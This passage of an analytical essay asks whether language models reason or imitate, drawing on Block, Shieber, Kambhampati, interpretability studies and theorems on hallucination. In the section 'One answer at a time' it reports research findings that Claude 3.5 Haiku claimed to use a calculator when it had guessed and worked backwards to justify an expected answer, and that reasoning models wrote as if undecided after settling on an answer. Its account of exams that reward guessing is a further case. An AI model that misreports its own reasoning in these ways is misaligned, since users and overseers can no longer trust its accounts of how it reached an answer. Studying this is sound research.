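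A language model would run out of storage even sooner. A model with a trillion learned numbers of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. If those bits were used as a lookup table with one bit per entry, they could cover every plausible exchange only up to about nine words long.

So chatbots don't use a complete table, but that doesn't show that they have a general ability. Shieber's calculation assumes that the judge picks at random from all possible conversations, and people don't. They ask about recipes, bugs in their code, rashes and the causes of the First World War, and much of what they ask resembles something that people have already answered online. A system could do very well on common questions and badly on the rest. Shieber discusses a version of this problem, in which a judge gets a convincing transcript by sticking to topics that the machine handles well, and later readers can't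 tell that the judge did so. He says this is why many researchers in his field had learned to be sceptical of published transcripts. Hinton's exchange with GPT-4 would deserve the same scepticism, since viewers saw one riddle that somebody else had chosen.

He claims only to have answered Block's argument, so passing Turing's test might still fail to prove intelligence for some other reason.

### Small programs that don't reason

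The counting arguments rule out a machine that stores its half of every conversation, but not a small program that relies on rules of thumb. For example, the rule "if a riddle says that something will happen by itself, advise waiting for it" fits on one line and applies to an unlimited number of riddles about fading paint, melting snow and ripening fruit. It gives the right answer to Hinton's riddle but the wrong answer to the version in which the paint takes three years to fade.

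Block anticipated this argument. He pointed out that most people would do far from perfectly in an hour-long test, because they misread sentences, get bored, free-associate or complain about the test. A machine that just had to match them might need only a fairly small store of conversations and "a bag of tricks" like ELIZA's. He admitted that the store would still eventually get too large, but thought the tricks might delay this for long enough.

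Programmers spent decades writing such tricks by hand for chatbots, and a determined questioner could still expose the chatbots in minutes. But pretraining can find millions of rules that programmers would not think of and combine them in ways they would not understand. The size argument therefore leaves two possibilities for a model that talks well, both compact enough to fit in it: general methods that count as reasoning, or a very large collection of rules that are usually right. Deciding between them requires some account of what training produces.

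### The argument from prediction

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this case in a 2023 conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He gave the example of a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters. On the last page, the detective is about to name the murderer, and the next word is the name. Sutskever argued that a model has to understand the story to predict that word well.

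The argument applies to far more than novels. Text is full of results that people reached by reasoning, such as the total at the bottom of a bill, the verdict at the end of a judgment and the next line of a proof. A model will predict these results better if it can work them out too, and training changes the model in whatever direction improves its predictions. On this argument, training on enough text should produce reasoning even though nobody trained the model specifically to reason.

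Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, goes further in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He argues that predicting all the text on the internet takes more intelligence than any of its authors has, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. For example, there is probably a list online in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Whoever wrote "8,633, 89, 97" could have picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them. A predictor that has seen only "8,633" has to find its factors, which takes far more work than multiplying them when the numbers are large.

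Predicting people's mistakes can also take more than working out the right answer. A pupil who adds 347 and 26 and forgets to carry the 1 will write 363. Predicting that answer requires knowing both how to do the addition and where pupils tend to make mistakes.

This is a sound argument about how hard the task is. We can infer less from it about how well any given model does the task, since every candidate can fail a very hard exam. Training rewards each improvement in prediction, but it may run out of data, time or network capacity long before the model can factor large numbers. It may also produce a method that takes less computation than reasoning and predicts nearly as well.

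An arithmetic example shows how much a predictor can reduce its penalty by working out the answer. Suppose a text contains "347 × 26 =" and then 9022, treated here as one token for simplicity. Measured in bits, which use logarithms to base 2, the penalty is one bit if the predictor gave the true token a probability of a half, two bits for a quarter, and so on. If the predictor knows only that the answer has four digits, it can do no better than spread its probability evenly over 9,000 numbers, and its penalty is about 13 bits. If it can multiply and gives 9022 a probability of 99%, its penalty is about 0.01 bits.

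Thirteen bits is a large penalty for one token, so training strongly favors a network that multiplies. But the predictor can avoid most of the penalty without multiplying 347 by 26. The last digits, 7 and 6, multiply to 42, so the answer ends in 2. A rough estimate puts it between 8,500 and 9,500. An old bookkeeper's check called casting out nines narrows it further. Dividing 347 and 26 by 9 leaves remainders of 5 and 8, and 5 × 8 = 40 leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer must also leave 4. The same check works with 7.

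| What the predictor has worked out | Numbers still possible | Penalty in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The answer has four digits | 9,000 | 13.1 |
| It also ends in 2 | 900 | 9.8 |
| It also lies between 8,500 and 9,500 | 100 | 6.6 |
| It also leaves 4 when divided by 9 | 11 | 3.5 |
| It also leaves 6 when divided by 7 | 1 | 0 |

Getting both the last digit and the rough size right removes half the penalty, and a model can do both without multiplying 347 by 26. A model with only these two rules would give answers that look right but are almost always wrong. Critics suspect that models in general work roughly this way, and interpretability researchers have found models doing arithmetic with similar rules.

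The bottom row is a bigger problem for the critics. A predictor with all four rules gets 9022 exactly, though it has never done long multiplication. Levesque would probably say it is close to multiplying in an unusual way. He accepts that a procedure can be "roundabout or clever or even bizarre" and still be addition, as long as it takes the numbers apart, builds the answer from the pieces and extends to any numbers. His example is a much faster way to multiply that mathematicians published in 1962, which looks nothing like the school method. Four rules don't extend to all numbers, because larger products have more candidate answers and need more remainders to rule them out. But a system that kept adding remainders as the numbers grew would have a general method. There may be no sharp line between using a set of tricks and working out an answer, and training can move a network gradually from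 one towards the other.

How far training moves a model towards reasoning depends on how much reasoning improves its predictions, and in a detective novel the improvement is small. At five bits per word, a novel of 100,000 words contains about 500,000 bits, and picking the murderer from eight equally likely suspects accounts for only three of them. A model can save far more bits by learning to spell, keep tenses consistent and remember the inspector's name. It can also save part of the three bits by learning that the murderer is rarely the first person the police arrest. If the novel is famous, the training text probably includes reviews that reveal the ending.

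Only a small share of text is impossible to predict without careful reasoning, so a model can become very fluent before it gains much from those passages. The early GPT models are consistent with this. A version of GPT-3 with about a thirteenth as many parameters as the largest also wrote fluent English, but it got only about half of the two-digit additions right, while the largest got them all right.

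More training might still help, because a model that has learned spelling and grammar has little left to gain from them, and harder passages account for more of its remaining penalty. Even if those passages are a small share of the training text, a small share of trillions of tokens is still billions. This is a reason to expect larger and better-trained models to do more reasoning than smaller ones, but it doesn't tell us when they will do enough. Developers also no longer rely on imitation alone. They use reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which gives no reward for getting tenses or the inspector's name right, or for an answer to 347 × 26 that ends in the right digit but is otherwise wrong.

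Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* rejects the common objection that a model doesn't reason because it "just predicts the next word". It argues that the objection confuses levels. At one level, people also predict what they will see and hear next, and nobody takes this to show that people don't think. This rebuts the objection but doesn't show that models reason, because "predictor" describes the job, and both a careful reasoner and a collection of shortcuts can do that job to some standard.

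### Whether simulated reasoning is reasoning

Some critics would say that a model working through a problem step by step is only simulating a person who reasons. Kempt and Lavie accept this description but deny that it matters. They think "stochastic parrot" was a fair name for models that had only been through pretraining, but not for reasoning models. Unlike a parrot, a reasoning model can use a step it has written down, find that it leads nowhere and try another. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and say this can be "purely behavioral". Children also learn a good deal of their reasoning by copying other people, well before they know why it works.

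They concede that simulated reasoning is brittle, because models lack common sense and experience of the world, and one wrong step can spoil everything after it. They also count it as one part of what people do when they reason. But they compare models with ordinary people rather than with Aristotle or Newton, and ordinary people also rely on habit and on methods they only half understand.

Block's lookup table is a problem for Kempt and Lavie's definition. If reasoning is purely behavioural, the table reasons, since it solves every problem put to it and could even print the working. Kempt and Lavie can exclude the table by appealing to "one's own" capacity, but then they are relying on what happens inside the machine as well as on its behaviour. Shieber's argument would serve them better. The table can't exist, so any actual machine that keeps solving unfamiliar problems does so in some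 other way.

Gilestro, a neurobiologist who studies insects, makes a different objection to the critics in *The Mimicry Trap*. He thinks that people often accept that a performance happened but deny that it is evidence of anything. His example from his own field is an experiment by Loukola and colleagues (2017), in which bumblebees watched another bee roll a ball to a target for a reward of sugar water. When their turn came, they rolled the nearest ball, although they had seen the other bee move one that was further away. They had imitated the goal of the action and not its details, but sceptics still looked for a simple reflex to explain their behaviour.

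Gilestro asks anyone who says that a model is only mimicking to name a test that would change their mind. The test must be one that somebody could run, it must count equally for people and animals, and the critic must choose it before seeing the result. This is a fair demand, and a critic can meet it by using changed problems like the three-year paint. Someone who says that models reason should likewise name in advance the failures that would count against that claim, instead of explaining each one afterwards as a slip.

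Searle's objection is harder to test. He argued that we have no more reason to expect a computer simulation of thinking to think than to expect a simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched. He claimed that a program consists only of rules for handling symbols. The same program could run on any suitable material, so in his view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, a description of the program leaves out whatever it is about brains that causes thought.

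A simulated storm isn't a real storm because a storm consists of water and wind, and the simulation has neither. But a computer that simulates a pocket calculator gives real sums, and one that simulates a chess player makes real moves that can beat a person. Whether reasoning is more like a storm or a sum depends on what "reasoning" means. If it means reaching conclusions through steps that depend on the premises, it is more like a sum, because steps carried out on a simulated notepad are still steps. If it also implies that someone understands or feels something, the simulation may leave that out.

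Block tried to extend the objection to cases where nothing seems to be missing from the behaviour. He imagined a computer that predicts everything you would type by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body. He wrote that it behaves as you do when you do philosophy, but isn't doing philosophy itself. This is hard to accept in the working sense of reasoning. If you would spot a bad premise and change your conclusion, the machine would too, by calculating each step your brain takes. Block made a similar claim about a robot that works out your thoughts from a theory of your psychology, but he later told Shieber that this claim went too far.

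"Simulation" can also mean reproducing only how something looks, and this meaning causes more trouble for Kempt and Lavie. An actor who plays a mathematician may write a flawless proof on a blackboard every night without understanding any of it. The particle machine, by contrast, simulates the process itself. Written reasoning that imitates how people think out loud could be either kind of simulation. Finding out which would require testing it on an unfamiliar problem, just as we would have to ask the actor to prove a different theorem.

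## Intermediate views and what "reasoning" means

Several researchers reject a straight choice between imitation and reasoning. One is Kambhampati (2024), who distrusts correct answers from language models as evidence of reasoning but doesn't think the models simply recite. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* illustrates his distrust with an old job interview question, why manhole covers are round. The first candidates to hear it had to think, and some worked out that a round cover can't fall through its own hole. Once the question was famous, a good answer mostly showed that the candidate had practised on lists of interview questions, and language models have practised on far more material.

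### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati thinks that a language model rebuilds a likely answer word by word from everything it has absorbed, rather than returning an exact stored record as a database does. He calls this approximate retrieval, and it explains both how a model can write something new and why it makes things up. He adds that models have almost as much trouble as people do memorizing anything exactly.

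Approximate retrieval is much broader than memorization, which *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines as reproducing an earlier sequence of tokens almost exactly. Memorization in this sense typically fails if the wording changes more than slightly. A test that rules it out doesn't rule out approximate retrieval, because a model could still blend its answer from many loosely similar texts.

Kambhampati has since extended the idea to reasoning models. He told Quanta Magazine that their written reasoning resembles mumbling to jog your memory, where the words hardly matter as long as they bring up something useful. He suspects that models usually don't learn the general procedure for a task. They can follow its steps up to a limit, the "inference horizon", which is higher in newer models.

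It is hard to say where approximate retrieval ends and reasoning begins. The pupil who adapted the proof about the square root of 2 also started by recalling a proof. If a model recalls a method and fits it to new premises, so that its answer changes when it should, it is reasoning in the working sense. Kambhampati has a stricter standard, which he calls "principled reasoning". He doesn't count a shortcut that usually works unless whoever uses it can establish from first principles that the result is correct. Many people who multiply correctly couldn't do that, so part of the disagreement is about how strict the standard should be. The rest is about his factual claim that models depend on familiar material more than a reasoner would.

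### Right for the wrong reasons

Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models give better answers than models without written reasoning. But the text they write doesn't necessarily reflect what happens inside them, and one can delete a lot of it without harm. In her own research, models did very well on a set of visual analogy puzzles partly by using surface-level shortcuts. For example, if a puzzle's rule is to keep the largest shape, and that shape is red in every example, "keep the red one" gives the right answers but fails when the largest shape is blue.

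She doesn't think this always matters. AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structure, is very useful even though it relies on statistical associations that nobody understands. But she wants the right answer for the right reason when people have to trust an answer they can't easily check. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied that it is more productive to discuss what models can do. He also dismissed a well-known critical study by Apple researchers, saying its results came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete.

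Bubeck may be right about the Apple study, but that doesn't resolve Mitchell's worry. A proof can be checked no matter who wrote it, but its correctness gives a patient little evidence about whether the same model's medical advice is based on the right symptoms. Her worry weakens as models get more variations of a question right, because a wrong reason that gave the right answer to every variation would be very hard to tell from the right one.

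### One answer at a time

Most adults know 7 × 8 from memory but have to work out 17 × 23. Some interpretability researchers think models are similar, reasoning on some questions and only appearing to on others. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. According to the summary *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the steps the model wrote for one problem matched the steps it had carried out. On a harder problem, it wrote that it was using a calculator when it had guessed. When the researchers gave it an expected answer to check, it worked backwards from that answer to justify it.

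In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in two large reasoning models. They used probes, small programs that predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. On easy questions that mostly tested recall, the probes could identify the answer long before a reader of the written reasoning could. The model kept writing as if it were undecided after it had settled on an answer. On difficult, multi-step science questions, the researchers found what they call genuine reasoning. Changes of direction and "aha" moments occurred almost only in responses where the probes' predicted answer shifted a lot.

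The probes show when a model settled on an answer but not how. A model that settles early may have recalled the answer or worked it out without writing anything down. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong et al., 2025) addresses this more directly, reporting a pattern of internal activity that acts like a switch between reasoning and recall. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that one pattern can separate reasoning questions from recall questions, but adds that studying a model at a single moment can't show whether the pattern will stay the same after further training.

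To judge each answer separately, researchers need a test that works on a single question. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes one. Models sometimes solved school mathematics problems with no written reasoning, and the test edits those problems in two ways to check whether the models were remembering the answers. Some edits change the meaning, as the three-year paint does in Hinton's riddle. Others are paraphrases, such as "loses its colour" for "fades", which should not change the answer of a model that reasons but may throw off one that relies on the wording. The test needs both kinds of edit because a model that guessed at random would often change its answer too.

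The view that models sometimes reason fits the evidence better than a flat yes or no, but it is hard to disprove unless someone says in advance which questions a model will reason about. Even a single answer can combine recall and reasoning. A doctor may recall the diseases that cause a rash and then use reasoning to rule out all but one, and a model might do the same.

### Disagreeing about facts and about a word

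In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about researchers who misled everyone, especially themselves, by naming a part of their program UNDERSTAND. According to Quanta Magazine, he advised them to call it G0034 instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood.

We can use the same trick here and call whatever a model does between question and answer G0034. Experiments can test whether G0034 gets the three-year paint question right, whether it still works when the words are unfamiliar, and whether deleting the written steps changes the answer. If two people agree on all such results but still disagree about whether G0034 is reasoning, they are disagreeing about what the word "reasoning" means.

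Some critics already put their case this way. *Position* (2025), from Kambhampati's group, sets aside whether a model's written steps are "human-like" and concludes that they often don't lead logically to the solution. In an experiment reported in *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati found that models trained on irrelevant steps did about as well as models trained on correct ones.

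How to define "reasoning" isn't an arbitrary choice. Philosophers have given reasons for different definitions, and the definitions differ in how much an experiment could tell us about whether a model reasons.

On the most permissive account, anything that draws the right conclusions from a wide range of premises is reasoning, whatever happens inside it. Researchers can test for reasoning in this sense directly, by supplying premises and checking the conclusions. The drawback is that Block's lookup table would satisfy this account, as it would Kempt and Lavie's definition.

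Another account requires the right kind of internal process. According to David Manheim's *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks that reasoning needs explicit operations on symbols, such as a rule with slots that any name can fill. Someone who has the rule "if all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C" can apply it to made-up things such as blickets as easily as to cats. A network without such slots should do worse with blickets, and researchers can also look for the slots inside a network. Experiments can therefore test this account, but only if its defenders specify what process would satisfy them instead of just rejecting every process that researchers find.

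In *What Is Inference?* (2014), the philosopher Paul Boghossian adds the "taking condition": to infer, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason. He proposed it because one thought can cause another without anyone inferring anything. In his example, a depressed person thinks "I am having so much fun", and this brings on the thought that there is so much suffering in the world. The person doesn't take the fun to be evidence of the suffering.

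Whether an experiment could help show that a model takes its premises to support its conclusion depends on what "taking" means. A "therefore" in the model's written reasoning is weak evidence of it, because models learn to write the word from people. If taking just means treating the premises as grounds for the conclusion, researchers can test whether a model gives up the conclusion when it learns that a premise is false, keeps it when an irrelevant remark turns out to be false, and objects when someone else draws a conclusion that doesn't follow. If taking means consciously grasping the support, these tests can't settle whether a model does it.

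The condition also faces a puzzle from Lewis Carroll's 1895 story about a tortoise who accepts every premise but won't draw the conclusion. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is itself a belief, the thinker has to reason from that belief too, which requires another belief, and so on without end. People do infer things, so at some point they must move from premises to conclusion without a further belief, and it isn't obvious why a network couldn't do the same.

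Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) treats reasoning as taking part in a practice in which speakers are answerable to each other for what they say. A person who says "That's red" takes on a commitment, so other people can ask for reasons, hold the speaker to what follows, and expect a retraction if the claim is wrong. A parrot can learn to squawk "That's red" at red things, but it doesn't know that red things are coloured or that they aren't green.

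Experiments can test part of this, by checking whether a model accepts what follows from its claims, defends them and withdraws the ones it can't defend. But people decide whether to hold the model itself responsible for what it says. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ruled on the case of a passenger who had relied on wrong advice about refunds from Air Canada's chatbot. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay, and the chatbot wouldn't have been a party to the case even if it had reasoned better.

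### Seven claims about parrots

People who call models "stochastic parrots" may be relying on any of these accounts. Manheim finds at least seven different claims behind the phrase and judges how each has fared.

| Claim | What it says about a model | Manheim's verdict | Could evidence refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian | It only follows learned frequencies of which token comes after which | Dead | Yes |
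| Optimization artefact | Its skill is a surface pattern that will collapse on unfamiliar problems | Ill or dead | Yes, and most easily |
| Unreasoning | It lacks the internal process that reasoning requires | Ill or dead | Yes, if the critic names the process |
| Frozen | It can't revise its beliefs, because training has ended | Dead | Yes, if changing its answers within a conversation would count |
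| Teleological | It has no goals of its own | Ill | Only if the critic says what would count as a goal |
| Social normative | Nobody can hold it accountable for what it says | Caged and unkillable | No, because it concerns the role people give the model |
| Spiritual | It lacks some ingredient that no computation supplies | Unkillable | No |

Some of these verdicts are too quick. Manheim rejects the Markovian claim because networks have rich internal representations that a list of token frequencies lacks. That refutes the claim in the table, but not Højer's claim that a model fits the formal definition of a Markov process. The frozen claim isn't fully refuted either. Manheim points out that even GPT-3 could learn from examples in its prompt, but a critic can reply that the network's weights didn't change. Their disagreement is then about what counts as revising a belief.

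A commenter on Manheim's essay notes that the list omits grounding, the connection between words and the things they refer to, which was the point of the octopus story. The commenter also distinguishes describing how language has worked so far from ruling that nothing else can count as language. Only the first approach gives people a reason to learn from a machine that surprises them.

The list is still useful because it makes changes of subject easier to notice. Manheim argues that a critic who loses on one claim can shift to another without admitting it, since both go by the same name. Similarly, a defender of models can refute the Markovian claim and then announce that models reason.

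### The mimicry trap

In 1772 eighteen prominent Bostonians examined Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved young African woman, because printers didn't believe she had written her own poems. They signed a statement that she had. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". Gilestro argues that no poem could have changed Jefferson's mind, because he had already decided what an African could be.

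Gilestro calls this pattern the mimicry trap. Someone in the trap starts out convinced that a certain kind of being can't have an ability. When such a being does something that would normally be evidence of the ability, the sceptic calls it imitation and stays convinced. Gilestro thinks many critics of language models have fallen into this trap, though he stresses that he is comparing the form of the mistake and not the wrongs done to enslaved people.

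Suppose "real understanding" is an extra ingredient that makes no difference to what a system does or to anything researchers could find inside it. Then every observation is equally likely with or without the ingredient, so no evidence can change the probability that a system has it. A person who starts 5% confident that a model understands will still be 5% confident after it has solved a thousand new problems.

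Gilestro's clearest target is Luciano Floridi's argument that models lack intelligence because intelligence requires engaging with meanings and models work only on the form of text. The conclusion follows from the premises, but a model's performance could count as evidence against it only if performance could count as evidence against the premise that models work only on form.

Gilestro also accuses Loru and colleagues of a double standard. The models they tested agreed with expert ratings of news outlets far more often than human volunteers did, yet Loru and colleagues called the models' judgment an illusion. This accusation is weaker, because researchers can test the claim of illusion by checking whether the models assessed the pages or relied on the outlets' reputations.

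The best reply to Gilestro is that some versions of "mere mimicry" make risky predictions. Kambhampati's group tested GPT-4 on Blocks World, where the task is to plan a series of moves that rearranges stacked blocks. GPT-4 got about 30% of the plans right. The group then disguised the problems by renaming the objects and actions, so that "pick up" might become "attack". Ordinary planning software can still solve the disguised problems because their structure is the same. GPT-4's performance fell sharply, as one would expect if it had been relying on familiar text. If its score had held steady, that would have been evidence against approximate retrieval.

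That was an old model, and newer results on the same test fit Kambhampati's hypothesis less well. Later in 2024 his group reported that o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, solved nearly all of the ordinary problems and about half of the disguised ones. The gap suggests that wording still mattered, but half is far too many to attribute to familiar phrases. Approximate retrieval is compatible with this result if the inference horizon has moved. To keep making risky predictions, its defenders would have to say which problems lie beyond the horizon before anyone tests a new model on them.

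Gilestro accepts that such critics are doing science. He asks them to provide a test, name the missing property, and explain why it belongs to intelligence rather than to something else, such as consciousness.

### What reasoning would show about minds

Testing whether a model reasons wouldn't settle whether it is conscious. A model could pass every test of reasoning and still experience nothing, and a newborn baby presumably feels hunger without reasoning about it.

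What language models write about themselves is unreliable evidence of consciousness, as Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) explain in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. Predators avoid monarch butterflies because their wing pattern goes with poison. Viceroy butterflies have a similar pattern, and in the usual account they have it because predators react to the resemblance. The pattern is therefore good evidence of poison in a monarch but not in a viceroy. Similarly, "hello" normally indicates that a speaker means to greet someone, but a toy that plays the word when switched on does so because its designers knew how children would react.

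Their argument about AI has the same structure. If something has a feature because that feature resembles one an audience takes as a sign, the feature by itself doesn't show that what it normally signals is present. Pretraining rewards a model for matching human text, and developers build models for readers who will find that text meaningful. So when a model writes that it is delighted to help, we can't infer that it is delighted, as we might with a person.

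Schwitzgebel and Pober leave open the possibility that models are conscious. A viceroy butterfly, which mimics the toxic monarch, might itself be poisonous, and a mimic might even acquire the hidden feature its appearance suggests because that was the easiest way to produce the appearance. They also accept that rewards for correct answers and successful actions make models less than pure mimics, though they think mimicry still explains most of why models talk as they do. Someone who believes that a mimic has the hidden feature needs either direct evidence of it or an argument that the appearance requires it.

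Researchers can test for reasoning by changing the premises and tracing what happens inside the network. The arguments from storage and prediction are meant to show that good enough imitation requires reasoning. Consciousness is harder to test for because scientists have no agreed theory of what produces it. Schwitzgebel and Pober doubt that any argument for consciousness in present or near-future systems would win general agreement.

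*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) argues for the opposite conclusion. It describes a hypothetical mimic whose behaviour nobody could distinguish from a person's, however long they spent with it. It argues that we know about other people's consciousness only through their behaviour, so to be consistent we must either accept that the mimic is conscious or doubt that other people are.

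But we know something about other people besides how they behave, which is that nobody designed them to copy the outward signs of consciousness. A rubber rattlesnake may look exactly like a real one, but a toy shop label is still good evidence that it's safe to pick up. Schwitzgebel and Pober would therefore presume that an alien who stepped out of a spaceship and greeted them was conscious, but they wouldn't presume this of a robot that was built to mimic people and greeted them the same way.

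## Why language models hallucinate, and the argument that reasoning is the cure

A mimic that copies only the outward signs may sooner or later give itself away, and many people think language models do this when they hallucinate. A chatbot that invents a court case or a book seems to show that it never knew what it was talking about. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A pure imitator writes what sounds right, meaning what people would be likely to write in that place.
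2. What sounds right is often false.
3. So a pure imitator hallucinates, especially where a false statement sounds as good as a true one.
4. A system that reliably avoids hallucinating must be checking its statements against one another and against what it knows.
5. Checking of that kind is reasoning.
6. So a system that talks fluently and rarely hallucinates is reasoning, and one that doesn't reason will give itself away.

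The first three steps describe pretraining quite well. Step 4 is weaker, because a program that answers "I don't know" to every question never hallucinates, even though it checks nothing. The argument also doesn't show that a system that hallucinates can't be reasoning, though people tend to draw that conclusion. A detective, for example, can reason well from poor evidence and still accuse the wrong person.

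### What would prevent each kind

| Hallucination | Example | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| An arbitrary fact that the training text rarely or never states | A stranger's birthday | Having the fact, or abstaining |
| A description of something that doesn't exist | The date of the "Battle for Wagner" | Noticing that there is no such thing |
| An invented citation | A dissertation title that nobody used | Looking it up, or abstaining |
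| A statement that contradicts the text, or that working it out would refute | Two Ds in "DEEPSEEK" | Reasoning |

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn. Nobody can work out a birthday from a name, so even a perfect reasoner would need to know the date or abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that it doesn't know.

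Reasoning could help more when models are asked about things that don't exist. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined parts of real names into more than 62,000 new ones, such as "Battle for Wagner", and discarded any that appeared in 2.3 trillion tokens of text. Six small open models treated the invented things as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether they existed, but 33.4% of the time when asked what they meant. The gap suggests that the models often explained things they would have said didn't exist if asked directly. Reasoning that checked one answer against the other would catch these errors.

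The scoring is harsh, though, because any answer except an abstention counts as a hallucination. One invented term is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a doctor who had never seen the phrase could reasonably work out what it ought to mean.

Invented citations are usually more convincing than invented birthdays, because a model has more to build them from. When Kalai and his co-authors asked three chatbots for the title of his dissertation, each gave a different, wrong title that sounded like his field. Associations like the one between a person and a field seem to mislead models more than fame does. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on 2,925 questions about scientists. One GPT model chose the wrong scientist 8.2% of the time when that scientist was the more famous candidate, and 13.5% of the time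 otherwise. The paper attributes the errors to links between particular people and institutions, awards or fields, which can override the detail that should decide the question. A reasoner might catch a title that clashes with what it knows about the author, but it usually has to look up a plausible title to check it.

Reasoning can correct some errors, such as miscounted letters. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, but the correct answer is 1. The model receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" rather than as letters, which makes counting hard. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and got it right. In harder cases, even strong models reason poorly. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on small simulated worlds of rooms, doors, fires and floods, in which a program keeps track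 of what is true. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrongly answered 0.4% of the questions about what was in view, but 25.3% of those about what an action would cause.

Counting such mistakes as hallucinations makes the argument partly circular. If every confident wrong conclusion is a hallucination, better reasoning reduces hallucination simply because it reduces mistakes in reasoning. The argument is more interesting if better reasoning would also prevent invented birthdays and citations.

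### The statistics of an unknown birthday

Pretrained models make up dates but rarely misspell words. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains the difference with photographs of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs if it has enough labelled photographs. If the labels give each pet's birthday instead, no program will learn to predict them, because there is no pattern to find.

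Kalai and his co-authors turned this idea into a theorem, which they restated in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). It links producing valid statements to judging whether a statement is valid. Take all the plausible responses and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Then give a judge a test in which half the items are valid responses from the training text and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the judge. It counts as accepting a response if it gives that response a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If the training text contains no errors, then:

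error rate ≥ 2 × (judging error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate on the left is the probability that the model produces a false response. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the responses it accepts and how often those responses occur in the kind of text it trained on.

Suppose a model has to state a stranger's birthday and can't abstain. One date is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so as a judge it rejects every date, including the right one. Half of the test items are valid, so its judging error rate is 1/2. It accepts nothing, so δ is 0. By the theorem, it must produce a wrong date at least 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 of the time, or about 99.7%. A random guess is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also about 99.7%.

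A model that can abstain can avoid all these errors by always writing "I don't know". This is consistent with the theorem because δ would then be large. But pretraining discourages it. People who write "she was born on" nearly always give a date next, so a model that predicted an admission of ignorance there would incur a high loss.

A second theorem estimates how often a model will face a birthday it has never seen. It uses a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species she has seen only once. Turing's estimate of the chance that her next bird will belong to a new species is 20 in 100. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthdays appear exactly once, then about 20% of new questions from the same source will be about people whose birthdays never appear. A calibrated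 model will get nearly all of those wrong. With a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training statements whose subject appears exactly once, |E| is the number of wrong answers per question, and N is the number of training statements. With 100 million birthday statements, an s of 20% and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is about 18%. With a million statements, it drops to about 8% because the estimate is less certain. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proved an earlier version that left out questions and abstentions.

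The second theorem covers only facts that follow no pattern. It isn't useful for capital cities, which appear many times in the training text, and it doesn't explain invented citations very well either, because authors publicize their papers and most titles appear more than once. Kalai and colleagues suggest instead that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. This fits Kambhampati's view that models have trouble memorizing anything exactly.

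Neither theorem depends on how the model computes its probabilities. A collection of shortcuts and a perfect reasoner would both have to make up birthdays if they had to continue text with well-calibrated probabilities. An invented birthday from a pretrained model is therefore almost no evidence about whether the model reasons, since both kinds of system would produce one about equally often. The theorems also don't show that every system must hallucinate. A program with a database and a calculator could answer the questions those tools cover and abstain from the rest.

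### Exams that reward guessing

After pretraining, developers could train a chatbot to say "I don't know", and to some extent they do. But nine of the ten popular language model tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for that answer. On those tests, a guess with even a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Developers choose between models partly by such scores, so they end up favouring models that guess.

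A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −3. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, which is above zero only when p is more than 75%. Answering gains 0.2 points on average when p is 80% and loses 0.2 when p is 70%. In general, if a wrong answer loses L points, answering is worthwhile only when p is above L/(1 + L).

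Kalai and his co-authors compared two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column of the table shows the models' results with the penalty of 3.

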